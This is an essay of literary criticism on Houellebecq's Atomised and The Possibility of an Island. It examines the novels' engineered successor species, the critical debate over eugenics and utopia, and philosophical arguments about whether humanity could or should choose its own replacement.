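# Houellebecq's Atomised and the idea of humanity making its own replacement

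## The novel and how its humans come to be replaced

*Atomised* is the second novel by the French writer Michel Houellebecq. Flammarion published it in Paris in 1998 as *Les Particules élémentaires*. Frank Wynne's English translation came out in 2000, as *Atomised* in Britain and *The Elementary Particles* in the United States. The French original sold well over 500,000 copies, and the book has since been translated into more than thirty languages, according to Morrey's *Michel Houellebecq* (2013).

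Most of the novel follows two unhappy half-brothers through late twentieth-century France. Its last pages recount the history of the twenty-first century, when scientists use one brother's work to create a new species that does not reproduce sexually, age or die. Humanity then lets itself die out in favour of the new species, without a war or an accident. Humans design and fund their successor and mostly accept it, though readers disagree about how real their consent is. The ending is an unusually complete example for considering whether humanity should make its own replacement, because it includes a reason for doing so, a method, a political campaign and an opposition.

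Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, even if humans die out. The successor in *Atomised* is a living organism, not a machine. Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to improve their own bodies and minds. In literary and cultural theory, posthumanism is thought that removes humans from the centre. Morrey reads all of Houellebecq's fiction as posthumanist in this sense, because it places people among the other animals and their lives within the long history of evolution. In the AI debate, "posthumanism" often means the wish for beings beyond humans, which is closer to what happens at the end of *Atomised*.

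### Two brothers and a diagnosis

Bruno Clément and Michel Djerzinski have the same mother, Janine, who leaves each of them in infancy with grandparents and goes to live as she pleases, first on the Riviera and then with a guru in California. Bruno is sent to a boarding school, where older boys beat and rape him. He becomes a literature teacher who thinks about little except sex, and tries prostitutes, nudist camps and swingers' clubs. He is briefly happy with a woman named Christiane. Then her back gives way, paralysing her, she kills herself, and Bruno enters a psychiatric hospital permanently.

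Michel feels hardly any desire. He is a successful molecular biologist whose work has produced a new breed of cow, but he takes no pleasure in it. In middle age he again meets Annabelle, who loved him when they were adolescents. She wants a child and becomes pregnant, but her doctors find cancer and end the pregnancy, and she too kills herself. Michel leaves France for Ireland. A November 2000 review in The New York Review of Books described Michel and Annabelle as shell-shocked and no longer able to love.

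In *Doléances d'un surhomme ou La question de l'évolution dans Les particules élémentaires*, Doré (2002) treats the brothers as opposites. Bruno stands for a humanity driven by desire and instinct, and Michel for the hope that reason might take charge of evolution. Neither man is happy. Michel's case matters here because getting rid of most of his desire has not helped him; he is still a separate person who will die.

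The brothers come closest to stating what has gone wrong when they discuss Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), in which the state breeds people in bottles and supplies them with sex and contentment. Bruno says that everyone calls the book a nightmare when it is really our idea of heaven. Michel thinks Huxley's society would fail. In Morrey's account of the argument, the decline of Christianity left behind rationalism and individualism, and rationalism strengthens individualism because a rational person knows that death is final and clings all the harder to the self. That self needs to stand out and feel superior. Even if a government shared out wealth fairly and made sure everyone had sex, the rivalry would go on, because people also want money and lovers as marks of rank. Michel adds that every serious religion and philosophy has recognised desire as a source of suffering and hatred.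 He says pleasure does no such harm, a distinction that matters a good deal to the design of the new species.

Houellebecq had already made the sexual half of this argument in his first novel, *Extension du domaine de la lutte* (1994, published in English as *Whatever*). Its narrator calls sex a second system of ranking, as merciless as money, in which some people have dozens of lovers and others have none. *Atomised* adds the claim that politics cannot fix this system, because it is caused by the separateness of human beings.

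That claim is open to doubt. Morrey finds support for parts of it in sociology, such as Alain Ehrenberg's history of depression as an illness of people tired of having to become themselves. But he also cites Jeffrey Weeks, who thinks the new individualism produces social forms of independence too, and points to the many kinds of family that have grown up since the traditional one loosened. If Weeks is right, Bruno and Michel's misery comes from a few bad decades and a bad mother, and abolishing the species is a disproportionate remedy. Houellebecq gives his characters no such alternative, and when Bruno's son comes to stay, the two have nothing to say to each other.

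### Metaphysical mutations

A short prologue has already placed Djerzinski's work within a theory of history. The novel defines a metaphysical mutation as a radical change in the world view that most people in a society hold. The narrator counts two before Djerzinski. The first was Christianity, which overtook the Roman Empire when the empire was at its strongest. The second was modern science, which did the same to the Christian order of the Middle Ages. Once such a change begins, it continues to its final consequences and overturns economies, political systems and moral codes. Only another metaphysical mutation can halt it.

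Azoulai (2022), in *Houellebecq*, notes that the phrase "metaphysical mutation" joins a scientific noun to a literary adjective, and that the narrator uses it as the unit for measuring the evolution of the species. The third mutation, which Djerzinski's research sets off, is literal because it changes people's genes, whereas the first two, Christianity and science, changed what people believed.

The theory also traces the brothers' troubles back several centuries to the second mutation, which was bound to produce individualism. The narrator describes the fifteenth to the twentieth centuries as a progressive dissolution and disintegration that only a third mutation could end. Doré points out how little this resembles ordinary talk of progress: the new species appears because humanity has reached a dead end, and nobody in the book regards it as humanity's greatest achievement. The theory is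 very convenient for the story, and the narrator's only two examples are a thin basis for a law of history.

### The epilogue, step by step

The narrator opens the epilogue by conceding that the brothers' story is a kind of fiction, a plausible reconstruction from partial memories, and then says that what follows belongs to History.

Djerzinski settles at Clifden, on the west coast of Ireland, and publishes between 2002 and 2009. Filleul lists the works in *L'"illimité émotionnel" dans Les Particules élémentaires de Michel Houellebecq*. In *Topology of Meiosis* (2002), Djerzinski argues that the cell division that makes eggs and sperm is itself a source of instability, so any species that reproduces sexually must be mortal. *Three Conjectures of Topology in Hilbert Spaces* (2004) is pure mathematics. Three more works follow in 2009: *Prolegomena to Perfect Replication*, *Meditation on Interweaving*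 and *Clifden Notes*, the last a mixture of memories, personal impressions and theory.

His main result is that any genetic code, however complex, can take a standard form so stable that no disturbance or mutation alters it. A cell with such a code could copy itself without error and without limit. In the novel, this means biologists could turn any animal species into a closely related one that reproduces by cloning and does not die. The new species would also stop evolving by natural selection, which needs inherited variation, so any later change would have to be somebody's decision.

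None of this is real biology. Morrey finds much of the science vague and some of it probably groundless, and the reviewer in The New York Review of Books calls a great deal of it bogus. This does little damage to the novel as a thought experiment, which works as long as readers suppose that somebody has found a method.

After finishing his work, Djerzinski disappears in March 2009. The narrator believes he walked into the sea. Filleul calls it suicide and is struck that he did not care to wait and see his theory put into practice.

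A follower named Hubczejak edits Djerzinski's last book, spreads his ideas and draws the conclusion that Djerzinski had left to others, that humanity should disappear and give birth to an asexual, immortal species that has left individuality behind. Hubczejak is more of a campaigner than a scientist. His movement's slogan "Demain sera féminin" (tomorrow will be feminine) reflects Djerzinski's belief, formed partly by watching wildlife documentaries, that women are better than men and that maternal love is the one trace of devotion in nature. UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, eventually votes the first funds for the project.

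Judaism, Christianity and Islam condemn the project as an attack on human dignity and on the special tie between human beings and their creator. Buddhist representatives, by contrast, observe that the Buddha began from the facts of old age, sickness and death, and might not have refused a technical solution to them. Secular humanists also oppose the project. The narrator explains their resistance almost as an anthropologist would, asking later readers to remember how central individual freedom, human dignity and progress were to people of the "materialist age".

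In Houellebecq's epilogue, the humanists are ignored rather than refuted. The narrator reports that by the time Hubczejak begins his campaign, the public no longer attaches any definite meaning to philosophical questions. The reputations of Foucault, Derrida and Deleuze, which the narrator thinks were absurdly inflated, have collapsed, and no new philosophy has taken their place. People trust scientists, who are proposing to replace humanity. The epilogue does not answer the objections to replacement that appeal to dignity and freedom.

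The first member of the new species is created on 27 March 2029, twenty years to the day after Djerzinski's disappearance, and the event is televised worldwide. In a short speech, Hubczejak says that humanity should be honoured to be the first species in the known universe to organise its own replacement.

Some fifty years later a few humans remain, mainly in regions where traditional religion kept its hold longest. They have fewer children every year, and the narrator regards their extinction as certain. Scattered violence continues but is declining. Doré summarizes this as humanity willingly giving up its place to its own creation. The book closes with a tribute to this "painful and vile" species, which was barely different from the apes but was still able to conceive of going beyond itself. The whole work is then dedicated to mankind.

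### What the new species has lost and kept

The new beings do not reproduce sexually, age or die naturally, but they still have sexual pleasure. Critics' summaries can be confusing on this point. Doré calls the new beings asexual and free of desire, while Filleul describes a society that replaces sexual reproduction with mass cloning but still has sexual relations, on a planned basis. The two descriptions are compatible if "asexual" refers only to reproduction. Hubczejak answers the worry that pleasure would be lost. Human skin contains nerve endings called Krause's corpuscles, which in the novel account for sexual sensation and lie mostly in the genitals. The genes that build them are known, so engineers can spread the corpuscles over the whole body. In keeping with Michel's exception for pleasure, the design removes the competition for partners but multiplies the sensation that people were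 competing for.

The new species also lacks genetic individuality, since all its members carry the same code. Hubczejak answers critics who fear the end of personality by pointing to identical twins, who become different people through their different histories despite sharing their genes, and who often feel unusually close to one another. He wants that closeness for everyone. He also calls the unique genetic code, of which humans are so proud, the source of their unhappiness. The example of twins is a fair answer to the charge that clones would be copies of a single person, but it is much weaker evidence that shared genes end rivalry, since many twins are rivals.

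Djerzinski also draws on quantum mechanics, in which particles that have interacted can share a state that cannot be split into a separate description of each. He takes this as a model for beings who are not wholly separate from each other. Hubczejak later claims that Djerzinski thereby restored the conditions that make love possible. Morrey, who finds the ending deeply romantic, connects this achievement with Djerzinski's feeling for Annabelle.

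The narrator states that science and art still exist among the new species, but that the pursuit of truth and beauty has become less urgent because personal vanity no longer drives it. Filleul quotes this passage, but it counts against his claim that the new beings cannot dream and so can neither make art nor develop the sciences. The narrator also says the species has overcome selfishness, cruelty and anger. To the remaining humans its world looks like a paradise, and its members sometimes call themselves gods, with a touch of humour.

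Houellebecq says little more about how the new beings live, although writers of utopias usually explain their arrangements at length, as Doré points out. He doesn't describe a working day, a household or a quarrel. French critics who accused him of promoting eugenics were therefore reacting to a sketch. He describes engineered successors more fully in *The Possibility of an Island* (2005), but the solitary clones of that novel are a separate invention. Houellebecq calls them neo-humans, a name Morrey once uses for the beings of *Atomised*.

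### Who has been telling the story

From the first page, the narrator speaks of late twentieth-century people in an odd past tense. The narrator says that their condoms sometimes slipped or burst, and then they died of AIDS, and that nobody knew how to live any more. Doré compares the tone to the way we talk about dinosaurs. The prologue includes verse in which an unexplained "we" lives in a halo of joy, through inexhaustible afternoons. The reader learns only in the epilogue that "we" are the new species and that the narrator is one of them, writing in about 2079.

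Doré considers this disclosure, more than the utopia, the main interest of the epilogue because it lets the novel describe humanity from the outside. It also changes the status of the earlier narrative, because the account of Bruno's misery and Michel's loneliness, the law of metaphysical mutations and the report that humans disappeared quietly all come from a member of the species that replaced them. Filleul notes that the narrator never knew Djerzinski and largely passes on the work of Hubczejak, a commentator of an earlier generation who was also the project's chief promoter.

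## Would the replacement be good?

If the narrator's account is accurate, members of the new species live without loneliness, cruelty or old age. The simplest argument for replacing humanity is that such lives are better than ours and that human nature prevents us from living them. This argument starts from a theory about why people suffer.

### The argument from suffering

Much of the theory resembles the philosophy of Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860), whom Houellebecq often quotes. Schopenhauer held that a single striving force, which he called the will, underlies everything in nature, and that each person is only a passing expression of it. As Morrey explains, Schopenhauer thought that wanting something is painful and that getting it brings brief relief, then boredom. He took this as proof that existence has no value of its own. In his view, people have roughly the same needs as other large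 animals but suffer more because they remember and anticipate. They also care far too much about being the particular individuals they are, an attachment he called "childish and altogether ludicrous". The only relief he offered was to give up individual desires. Schopenhauer noted how close his philosophy was to Buddhism, which also traces suffering to desire.

A monk can quieten his desires through years of practice, but the next generation is born with the same desires. Governments cannot solve the problem either, if Michel is right that rivalry would outlast any fair sharing of money and sex. A genetic change would permanently give everybody what the monk achieves alone and with difficulty. The motive for this argument is compassion, and it does not require contempt for humanity. It resembles the wish to rid a family of a hereditary disease, except that the disease here is being a separate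 person who competes, ages and dies.

Schopenhauer is an awkward ally for defenders of the new species, however. He imagined a utopia in which lovers find each other at once and stay together without difficulty, and he predicted that some of its inhabitants would die of boredom or hang themselves while others would fight and kill. A defender can reply that Schopenhauer was writing about humans, whose wills stay the same whatever their circumstances, whereas Djerzinski's followers change the creature itself. But the new species keeps human pleasures, and Houellebecq does not explain why beings with unlimited time and pleasure would not get bored. Boredom does not seem to worry him. Morrey reports that when the German weekly *Die Zeit* asked Houellebecq about his dream of eternal life, he imagined living in a cave where not much happens, and said he did not find it boring to repeat forever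 the things he liked.

The claim that only biology can help can also be challenged. Morrey cites the philosopher John Dupré, who points out that even if men's brains contained a mechanism inclining them towards very young women, it would be only one of several influences on their choice of partner. He also cites Mary Midgley, who observed that most large predators rarely attack their own kind, so human violence is not simply an animal inheritance. Morrey finds Houellebecq's picture of evolution as a brutal struggle rather dated, and thinks it encourages the reactionary conclusion that social change is impossible. If custom and upbringing strongly shape human rivalry, changing them could achieve some of what Hubczejak expects from new genes. But no reform of custom will abolish ageing and death, so this objection weakens the case for replacement but doesn't refute it.

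### Houellebecq's interviews and the charge of eugenics

Houellebecq has defended genetic modification in his own name. In *The Books Interview*, Stevenson interviewed him in London when his first novel was about to appear in Britain. He told her that he knew the classic objections, but that the advantages of acting to modify the genetic code "far outweigh any objections". He also maintained that *Atomised* was simply science fiction, which Stevenson found disingenuous. *Le roman comme accélérateur de particules. Autour de Houellebecq* (Monnin, 1999) lists other interviews from the same period, including one in the Swiss newspaper *Le Temps* titled "On peut faire mieux que l'humanité" (we can do better than humanity).

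It is hard to know how seriously to take these remarks. Monnin notes that in the same months Houellebecq called himself a communist and even a Stalinist, spoke in favour of the disappearance of males, and claimed to hold to Kant's absolute morality. Monnin wonders whether Houellebecq was deliberately confusing French intellectuals who mainly wanted to know whether he was on the left or the right. Modifying the genetic code is also a different proposal from replacing the species. Someone could welcome genetic modification as a treatment for disease and be appalled by Hubczejak's programme.

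Many French critics nevertheless took the ending as a case for eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling its heredity, and therefore as complicit with fascism. The quarrel led the editorial board of *Perpendiculaire*, a left-leaning literary review, to dismiss Houellebecq in 1998. According to Morrey, the board objected to the views expressed in the novel about May 1968 and genetic modification, which Houellebecq had partly confirmed in interviews. The Paris Review (2010) gives a different reason, that his attack on sexual liberation had offended the staff, and does not mention eugenics. His publisher, Flammarion, retaliated: it stopped publishing the review and dropped its other authors. Stevenson remarked at the time that the French had argued far more about whether his views on eugenics justified the ban than about the views themselves.

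The charge is partly right. Hubczejak's scientists design heredity because they judge the existing type of human being to be defective. Michel also speaks of eugenics with disturbing calm. In the conversation about Huxley, he treats Nazism as a delay to research, saying that biology would have advanced much faster if the Nazis had not discredited the idea of improving the race for decades. But twentieth-century eugenicists sorted people into those who should breed and those who should not, and the epilogue contains no such sorting. No one is to have successors of their own kind, whatever their race, health or intelligence. The comparison with fascism is a good reason to distrust the people running the project, but it does not settle whether the world they make is better than ours.

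### Doubts about the paradise

Boucher (2016), in *Les spectres du totalitarisme dans Les Particules élémentaires*, argues that this world is itself totalitarian, though he concedes that it has no concentration camps or police terror. Much of his evidence is names and wording. Djerzinski shares his surname with Felix Dzerzhinsky, who founded the Cheka, the first Soviet secret police. When Hubczejak announces that humanity must "disappear", Boucher suggests that the word could easily mean "exterminate". He also suggests that the "world government" Hubczejak's movement wants could be a cover for total power. These are suspicions, and little in the epilogue confirms them.

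Boucher's argument about the narrator is stronger. Houellebecq tells the story in the third person and largely in the French literary past tense, which makes events seem settled in advance, and the narrator belongs to the new species. In the opening verses the narrator declares that the new beings do not despise the people of the past. Boucher thinks this is false, and points to the narration's scorn for the novelist Philippe Sollers and the New Age movement, although he recognises that the narrator's opinions are sometimes hard to separate from Bruno's. He concludes that the happy ending is a lie. The narrator's scorn does not prove that the new species is miserable, but the narrator is also the only source for the claim that it is happy.

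Jack (2006), in *Science fiction as historical novel*, reads the ending as a warning. He borrows Freud's observation that dreams cannot express "if", so a condition appears in a dream as something that happens. Jack proposes putting the "if" back into the epilogue, which would then mean roughly that if people give up looking for political remedies and accept the world as science finds it, this is where they will end up. He admits that many readers instead feel relief when the epilogue puts the intolerable present in the past. Uherková (2024), in *Posthumanizmus a románové dystópie Michela Houellebecqa*, likewise classes *Atomised* as a dystopia that works as a subversive allegory.

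Monnin is less interested in whether the utopia is attractive. He finds it banal, an old wish to merge with others so that being separate no longer hurts. He thinks only the cloning is new, and that even this was an obvious choice soon after scientists had cloned a sheep. He treats the utopia as a symptom of its time rather than a prediction. His epigraph is Houellebecq's remark that he writes novels because he finds it easier to identify painful problems than to solve them.

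Even if an ending is a warning or a symptom, the world it describes may still be a good one. To show that replacement would be a mistake, a critic has to say what would be lost. The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek discusses *Atomised* in his essay "No Sex, Please, We're Post-Human". In the passage that Jack quotes, Žižek writes that humanity replaces itself to avoid "the deadlock of sexuality", and that its successors feel no real passion and none of the intense self-assertion that can lead to destructive rage. Jack thinks Žižek reads this utopia without irony. Kahambing (2018), in *Without Sex*, finds the essay more divided, with the end of sexuality both alluring and traumatic.

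Two later essays help explain what might be lost. *Sexuality in the Posthuman Age* (Žižek, 2016) discusses biocosmism, a Soviet movement of the 1920s whose supporters hoped to remake human beings biologically. Their New Man would not need sex and would register pain only as information, as a machine registers overheating. Žižek then quotes François Balmès on cloning, which in principle allows people to do without a partner, and so without the other sex or any otherness: "one perpetuates oneself without alteration". *Is There A Post-Human Sexuality?* (Žižek, 2024) adds that intense sexual desire goes numb when people can have limitless pleasures without another human being.

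The members of the new species have one another, but with shared genes and heightened sensation they may well feel more than humans do and long for less. Hubczejak regards this as the cure. A critic who follows Balmès would object that it removes the encounter with someone truly different, who might have refused. Defenders can answer that beings who have never known that encounter will not miss it. That is probably true, but people born deaf may not miss music either, and few would conclude that music is worthless. The disagreement is about whether love between separate people is good enough to justify the loneliness and rivalry that come with it. The lives of Bruno and Michel suggest it is not, though Houellebecq chose to kill off the two women who might have made them happy.

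### The neo-humans

Houellebecq returned to the subject seven years later in *The Possibility of an Island*, which portrays engineered successors much less cheerfully than *Atomised* does. Its main character, Daniel, is a successful comedian who becomes half-heartedly involved with the Elohimites, a cult that promises immortality through cloning. In the distant future, his clones Daniel24 and Daniel25 study his autobiography and comment on it.

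The neo-humans begin life with the bodies of eighteen-year-olds, so they have no childhood. They have no digestive tract and live on sunlight, a little water and a few mineral salts. Each lives alone in a secure compound and has contact with others only at a distance. They follow a manual, *Instructions for a Peaceful Life*, that covers every conceivable event, because making a decision might awaken a desire. They no longer laugh or cry. They concluded from their study of history that the sensitivity of human skin was partly to blame for the anguish of going without a loving touch, so they deadened their own nerve fibres. Hubczejak's plan in *Atomised* is instead to make the skin more sensitive.

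Many readers will find this life bleak, and above all boring. Morrey replies that they are judging a society thousands of years away by human concerns, such as individuality, sex and the fear of death, which may mean nothing to the clones. Readers who condemn the neo-humans on these grounds are assuming what they need to prove. He draws on the critic Fredric Jameson, who argues that the inventors of utopias set out to remove the causes of suffering, not to design a comfortable life. Morrey is writing about the neo-humans, but the same defence could also be made of the new species in *Atomised*.

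It also weakens the case for replacement. The belief that a world with less suffering is better is itself a human value. Morrey himself describes Houellebecq's preoccupation with suffering as a remnant of humanism, since from a strictly evolutionary point of view, a species' adaptation to its surroundings matters and the pain of individuals does not. If we can't use human values to judge the successors' lives bad, we can't use them to judge those lives good either, and the argument from suffering loses its first premise.

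The neo-humans do not meet the standard they set for themselves, which is perfect serenity. One of them, Marie23, hears rumours of a community living together where Lanzarote used to be, and leaves her compound. Daniel25 follows her example. He reports that the attempt to live without desire has led to sadness, melancholy and a listless apathy that is eventually fatal, and he calls his own departure evidence that the experiment has failed. He walks across a ruined Spain and the dried-up bed of the Atlantic, finds no community, and stays there anyway, with perhaps sixty years of identical days ahead of him. Morrey concludes that this utopia fails even on its own terms.

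It is unclear how far this verdict applies to *Atomised*. The neo-humans are solitary and numb, while the beings in the earlier novel have company and pleasure, so Daniel25's misery may only show that isolation is bad. A novelist can also make an invented species as happy or as miserable as he likes. Still, *Atomised* sketches its paradise in only a few pages, and when Houellebecq later described in detail how creatures without human desire would live, he had one of them abandon that life.

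### Why make successors at all?

The argument from suffering has a gap that neither novel fills. If ending suffering is all that matters, humanity could die out without creating a new species. Schopenhauer came close to this conclusion in a passage that Morrey quotes, where he asked whether people who decided about procreation on purely rational grounds would not pity the coming generation enough to spare it "the burden of existence". Anyone who prefers Hubczejak's programme to extinction without a replacement must also believe that the new beings' lives are positively good and worth creating for that reason.

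Philosophers disagree about whether that can be a reason. On the impersonal view, an outcome can be better even if it is better for nobody who would otherwise have existed. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone. The comparison below illustrates the difference with invented numbers, and it comes from neither Houellebecq nor his critics.

Imagine that ten people are alive now. If humanity continues, ten more people will live later, and each of the twenty lives will contain 15 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, for a welfare of 5. If the new species replaces humanity, the ten living people each lose one unit of happiness, because they have no children and see their culture ending. Ten successors follow, each with 20 units of happiness and no suffering. If humanity dies out without a replacement, the ten people die childless and nobody comes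 after them.

| Future | Welfare of each person alive now | Welfare of each later being | Total suffering | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity continues | 5 | 5 | 200 | 100 |
| The new species replaces humanity | 4 | 20 | 100 | 240 |
| Humanity dies out without successors | 4 | none | 100 | 40 |

Someone who counts only suffering has no reason to prefer replacement to extinction without a replacement, since total suffering is 100 in both cases. Someone who takes the impersonal view and adds up welfare will choose replacement by a wide margin. Averaging welfare gives the same order (12 for replacement, 5 for continuing and 4 for extinction).

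On the person-affecting view, replacement is not an improvement. Each of the ten living people is worse off, with a welfare of 4 instead of 5. The successors have wonderful lives, but they would never have existed without the replacement, so it has not saved them from worse lives. Raising their welfare from 20 to 2,000 would make no difference. This assumes that coming into existence is not a benefit. Some philosophers think it can be, and they could count the successors as beneficiaries and side with the impersonal view.

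The result also depends on the small loss to the living. If the ten people were glad to be the last generation, and had a welfare of 6 instead of 4, both views would favour replacement over continuing. The successors' score matters even more to the impersonal view, and we have only the narrator's word that it would be high. If the successors turned out like Daniel25, with a welfare of, say, −2 each, the total for replacement would fall to 20, below the total for leaving the planet empty.

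## Could a species choose its own replacement?

Even if replacing humanity would be good, it is hard to see why people would do it. Morrey raises this difficulty about *The Possibility of an Island*. He can easily imagine a more advanced species supplanting its ancestors through war or a better use of resources, but no species has ever knowingly invented its evolutionary successor and then submitted to it. Houellebecq's humans seem especially unlikely to be the first, since he portrays them as animals who live for short-term pleasure and are driven by evolution to preserve their species. Stepping aside would be a triumph of reason over desire, and Morrey notes that such triumphs are rarest where reproduction is concerned.

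The evolutionary half of this puzzle is weaker than it looks because, as Morrey himself points out, species do not seek anything. Individuals may seek to copulate, and the survival of the species is only a consequence. So humans have no instinct to preserve humanity that they would have to overcome. They have desires for sex, comfort and often children, and they can pursue one without the others.

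In the later novel, people turn against having children and living into old age. Florida has housing complexes that children may not enter, and the Elohimites apply the old anti-drugs slogan "Just say no" to procreation. Daniel neglected his son, who killed himself, and he calls this neglect perhaps the only noble act of his life because he believes it broke a chain of suffering. After Daniel's lifetime, almost everyone past a certain age commits suicide, which people call a "departure". The usual age is about sixty worldwide and as low as fifty in the most developed countries. People who want pleasure now, and resent whatever gets in its way, can shrink their own species without meaning to and without any triumph of reason. Their appetites do not explain why they would also build a successor.

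### A religion of cloning

Morrey argues that humanity would need a mass conversion of a religious kind to choose its own replacement, even if many converts had worldly motives. He thinks the last two thousand years show that conversions on this scale can happen. Houellebecq has himself said, similarly, that he suspects a society without religion is in the end suicidal. He also expects technologies of immortality to revive religion, since people will need one to make sense of living forever. Morrey adds that liberal democracy is poorly placed to bring about such a change, because it encourages the selfish desires that people would have to give up.

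In *The Possibility of an Island*, a cult called the Elohimites brings about the conversion. Houellebecq modelled it on the Raëlians, a real movement whose founder, Claude Vorilhon, teaches that extraterrestrials created human life. The Elohimites practise nudism and free love, although their prophet keeps a harem for himself. After he seduces an Italian man's wife, the husband murders him, and the other leaders pass the killing off as a miracle by presenting the prophet's son as the prophet reborn in a younger body. The cult then spreads around the world, partly because it imposes no moral code. Members leave their DNA with the cult and look forward to satisfying their physical desires without limit.

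This explains who pays for the cloning and why, but it does not fully solve Morrey's puzzle. The converts want to go on living and have no wish to make way for anyone. The early generations of clones change the programme's direction, and Daniel25 remarks that his life is far from the one the original Daniel would have wanted. The clones also feel no duty towards the people who made them. Daniel predicts that the new species will owe humans no more than humans owed lizards or jellyfish.

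Disasters then kill most of humanity. The First Decrease, which follows the detonation of nuclear weapons in the polar ice, cuts the population from fourteen billion to seven hundred million, and a long drought kills many of the survivors. The neo-humans survive because they can live on sunlight. Snyman (2008) reads the later novel as both questioning and continuing the project of *Atomised*. The novel makes an agreed succession harder to believe in, since the neo-humans mostly just outlive everyone else.

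In *Atomised*, people put their faith in science rather than in a cult. *Saint Augustin enfin cloné ?* (Zahnd, 2016) quotes Michel's research director, Desplechin, who says the West has sacrificed its religion, its happiness, its hopes and finally its life to its need for rational certainty. According to the narrator, even followers of the New Age really trusted only science. This could count as a conversion in Morrey's sense, and it is close to what the novel means by a metaphysical mutation. But Zahnd also notes the narrator's remarks that Hubczejak constantly underestimated how much people's view of the world would have to change along with their biology, and that he grossly misunderstood the philosophical stakes. If Hubczejak, the chief campaigner, did not understand what he was proposing, his audience probably understood it no better.

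### Does humanity have a will?

The British political philosopher John Gray would regard the question as a mistake. In *Straw dogs*, Gray (2002) attacks the belief that humans are radically different from other animals, which he finds in nearly every school of Western thought. In a passage that Morrey quotes, he says nobody expects whales or gorillas to become masters of their destinies, and he sees no reason to expect it of humans. Individuals may have purposes, he argues, but species "are only currents in the drift of genes". If a posthuman species ever appears, Gray expects it to emerge haphazardly from struggles between big business, organised crime and the hidden parts of government. He also does not think humankind controls its inventions, and in an extract on the website Farnam Street he calls technology "an event that has befallen the world".

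John Dupré is more hopeful. He points out that people acquire culture from their own generation as well as from their parents, and can pass on what they have learned. Human nature therefore changes much faster than natural selection alone would allow. He sees no obstacle to directing this change, even towards freedom and justice, and suggests that human nature may in the long run be of human making.

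Gray is right that a species cannot make decisions. But the businesses, criminals and officials on his own list all have purposes, and UNESCO can vote to fund a project even if humanity has no collective will. The remaining disagreement is about whether the outcome is likely to be what anyone intended.

Several of Morrey's examples support Gray's view. Bruno's generation picked up its sexual habits from friends, the media and the American counterculture, and nobody planned the loneliness that followed. Morrey also cites Francis Fukuyama on the effects of ultrasound scans and legal abortion in Asian countries where parents prefer boys. Fukuyama expected that about a fifth of China's men of marrying age would soon be unable to find a partner, a result that none of the couples who chose sons had intended. Another writer, Chris Hables Gray, thinks that parents will push hardest for cloning, whatever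 governments say, as they did for surrogacy and in vitro fertilisation. The succession in *Atomised* is much tidier, because Hubczejak announces his goal in advance and reaches it. This is closer to Dupré's view, but it is also a reason to find the story implausible.

Two critics of both novels describe humanity's replacement as something between a plan and an accident. Sreenan (2019), in *Universal, acid*, argues that an evolutionary view of human beings and a free-market economy depend on each other in these books, and together make cloning both possible and necessary. If he is right, humans choose their replacement only in a limited sense, because it is their only way out.

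In *Less Human, More Ourselves*, Malone sees humanity as negating itself. She emphasises the advertising campaigns in the two novels, which present being human as one consumer choice among many, and asks, "Why change yourself, when you could change your species?" She compares humanity to Bartleby, the clerk in Herman Melville's story who answers requests with "I would prefer not to". The comparison fits people who stop having children better than it fits Hubczejak and his researchers, who work for years to create humanity's replacement.

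### Three ways to will a replacement

These writers do not all mean the same thing by "choice". Each person might freely choose a replacement, institutions might decide on it for everyone, or people might merely acquiesce once it is under way. *Atomised* offers very different amounts of evidence for each possibility.

The novel offers the least evidence of free individual choice. Houellebecq mentions no referendum, and the epilogue never shows an ordinary couple deciding whether to have a child. Even if every couple freely decided against it, they would have chosen childlessness for themselves, not the end of humanity. The Asian parents in Fukuyama's example show how much these two decisions can differ.

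The novel's view of human freedom makes it even harder to see how a species could choose its own replacement. Houellebecq compares voters in a democracy to the turbulence of a river around the pillar of a bridge, which may be unpredictable but is not free. In Michel's later theory, which Zahnd examines closely, human behaviour is as strictly determined as any other natural system, except in extremely rare circumstances when a new pattern spreads through the brain and a person acts freely. Houellebecq writes that Christians called this the operation of grace.

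Zahnd finds two moments that test the theory. As a girl, Annabelle spends ten minutes deciding whether to ring Michel's doorbell, then goes home. About twenty-five years later, she asks him for a child. He smokes and tries to think it over, realises that thinking will not help, and says "J'accepte" (I accept). Zahnd considers this a free act, and finds it ironic that Michel exercises his freedom by agreeing to conceive a mortal child, which no clone could do. His decision is also the opposite of what humanity does in the epilogue.

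But if determinism means that nobody acts freely, then people who resist a conqueror are not free either, and agreeing to be replaced is no more suspect than agreeing to marry. In ordinary life, we judge consent by whether people understood the proposal and could have refused it. The public in *Atomised* probably understood it poorly, because philosophy had been discredited. The narrator mentions no compulsion, so individuals could apparently refuse to stop having children, but they could not refuse to live in a world that was passing to another species.

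There is much better evidence that institutions made the decision. Hubczejak had been open about his goal, so the UNESCO delegates who voted for the first funds could hardly claim that he had misled them. It is less clear that they had the right to decide. Governments can commit their citizens to wars, but a vote to fund research is a strange way to authorise the end of the human race. The religions that condemned the project also had far more followers than Hubczejak's movement could have had when it began.

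The narrator reports that humans acquiesced in their replacement. In the translation Malone quotes, the epilogue describes "the meekness, the resignation, perhaps even the relief" of humans at their own passing. People are usually resigned to something because they believe they cannot prevent it, so their resignation is little evidence of what they would have chosen earlier. By the time the narrator is writing, everyone under fifty was born after the first member of the new species, so nobody could have asked them in advance.

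The hardest case is the people in the religious regions, whose faiths rejected the project but who also have fewer children every year. They may have changed their minds, or they may have lost heart in a world that other beings now run. Their birth rate would fall in either case, so it doesn't show that they chose to be replaced.

### The successor as witness

All of this assumes that the narrator's account is accurate. Doré argues that Houellebecq creates an illusion of neutrality by choosing a narrator who seems to stand outside time and human feeling. But this narrator has an obvious interest in saying that humans gave up the earth willingly, because that makes the new species' claim to it look much better. Zahnd also thinks the narrator's judgement is not always reliable, and sees Houellebecq's irony in the praise of Hubczejak.

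In the novel, Michel compares human memory to the "consistent histories" that the physicist Robert Griffiths introduced in 1984 to link quantum measurements into a plausible narrative. Someone can build such a history from selected measurements and maintain it without contradiction, but cannot say that it is true. The narrator's report of a calm extinction is consistent in this way. It would fit a humanity that was glad to go, but it would fit an exhausted or frightened one equally well if few people fought back.

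*The Possibility of an Island* gives another reason to be cautious about how successors describe humanity's decline. Daniel24, himself a successor, writes that humanity's rapid decline looked like a collective suicide. But the decline included the flooding of almost all of Asia, and most of the people who drowned had presumably not chosen to die.

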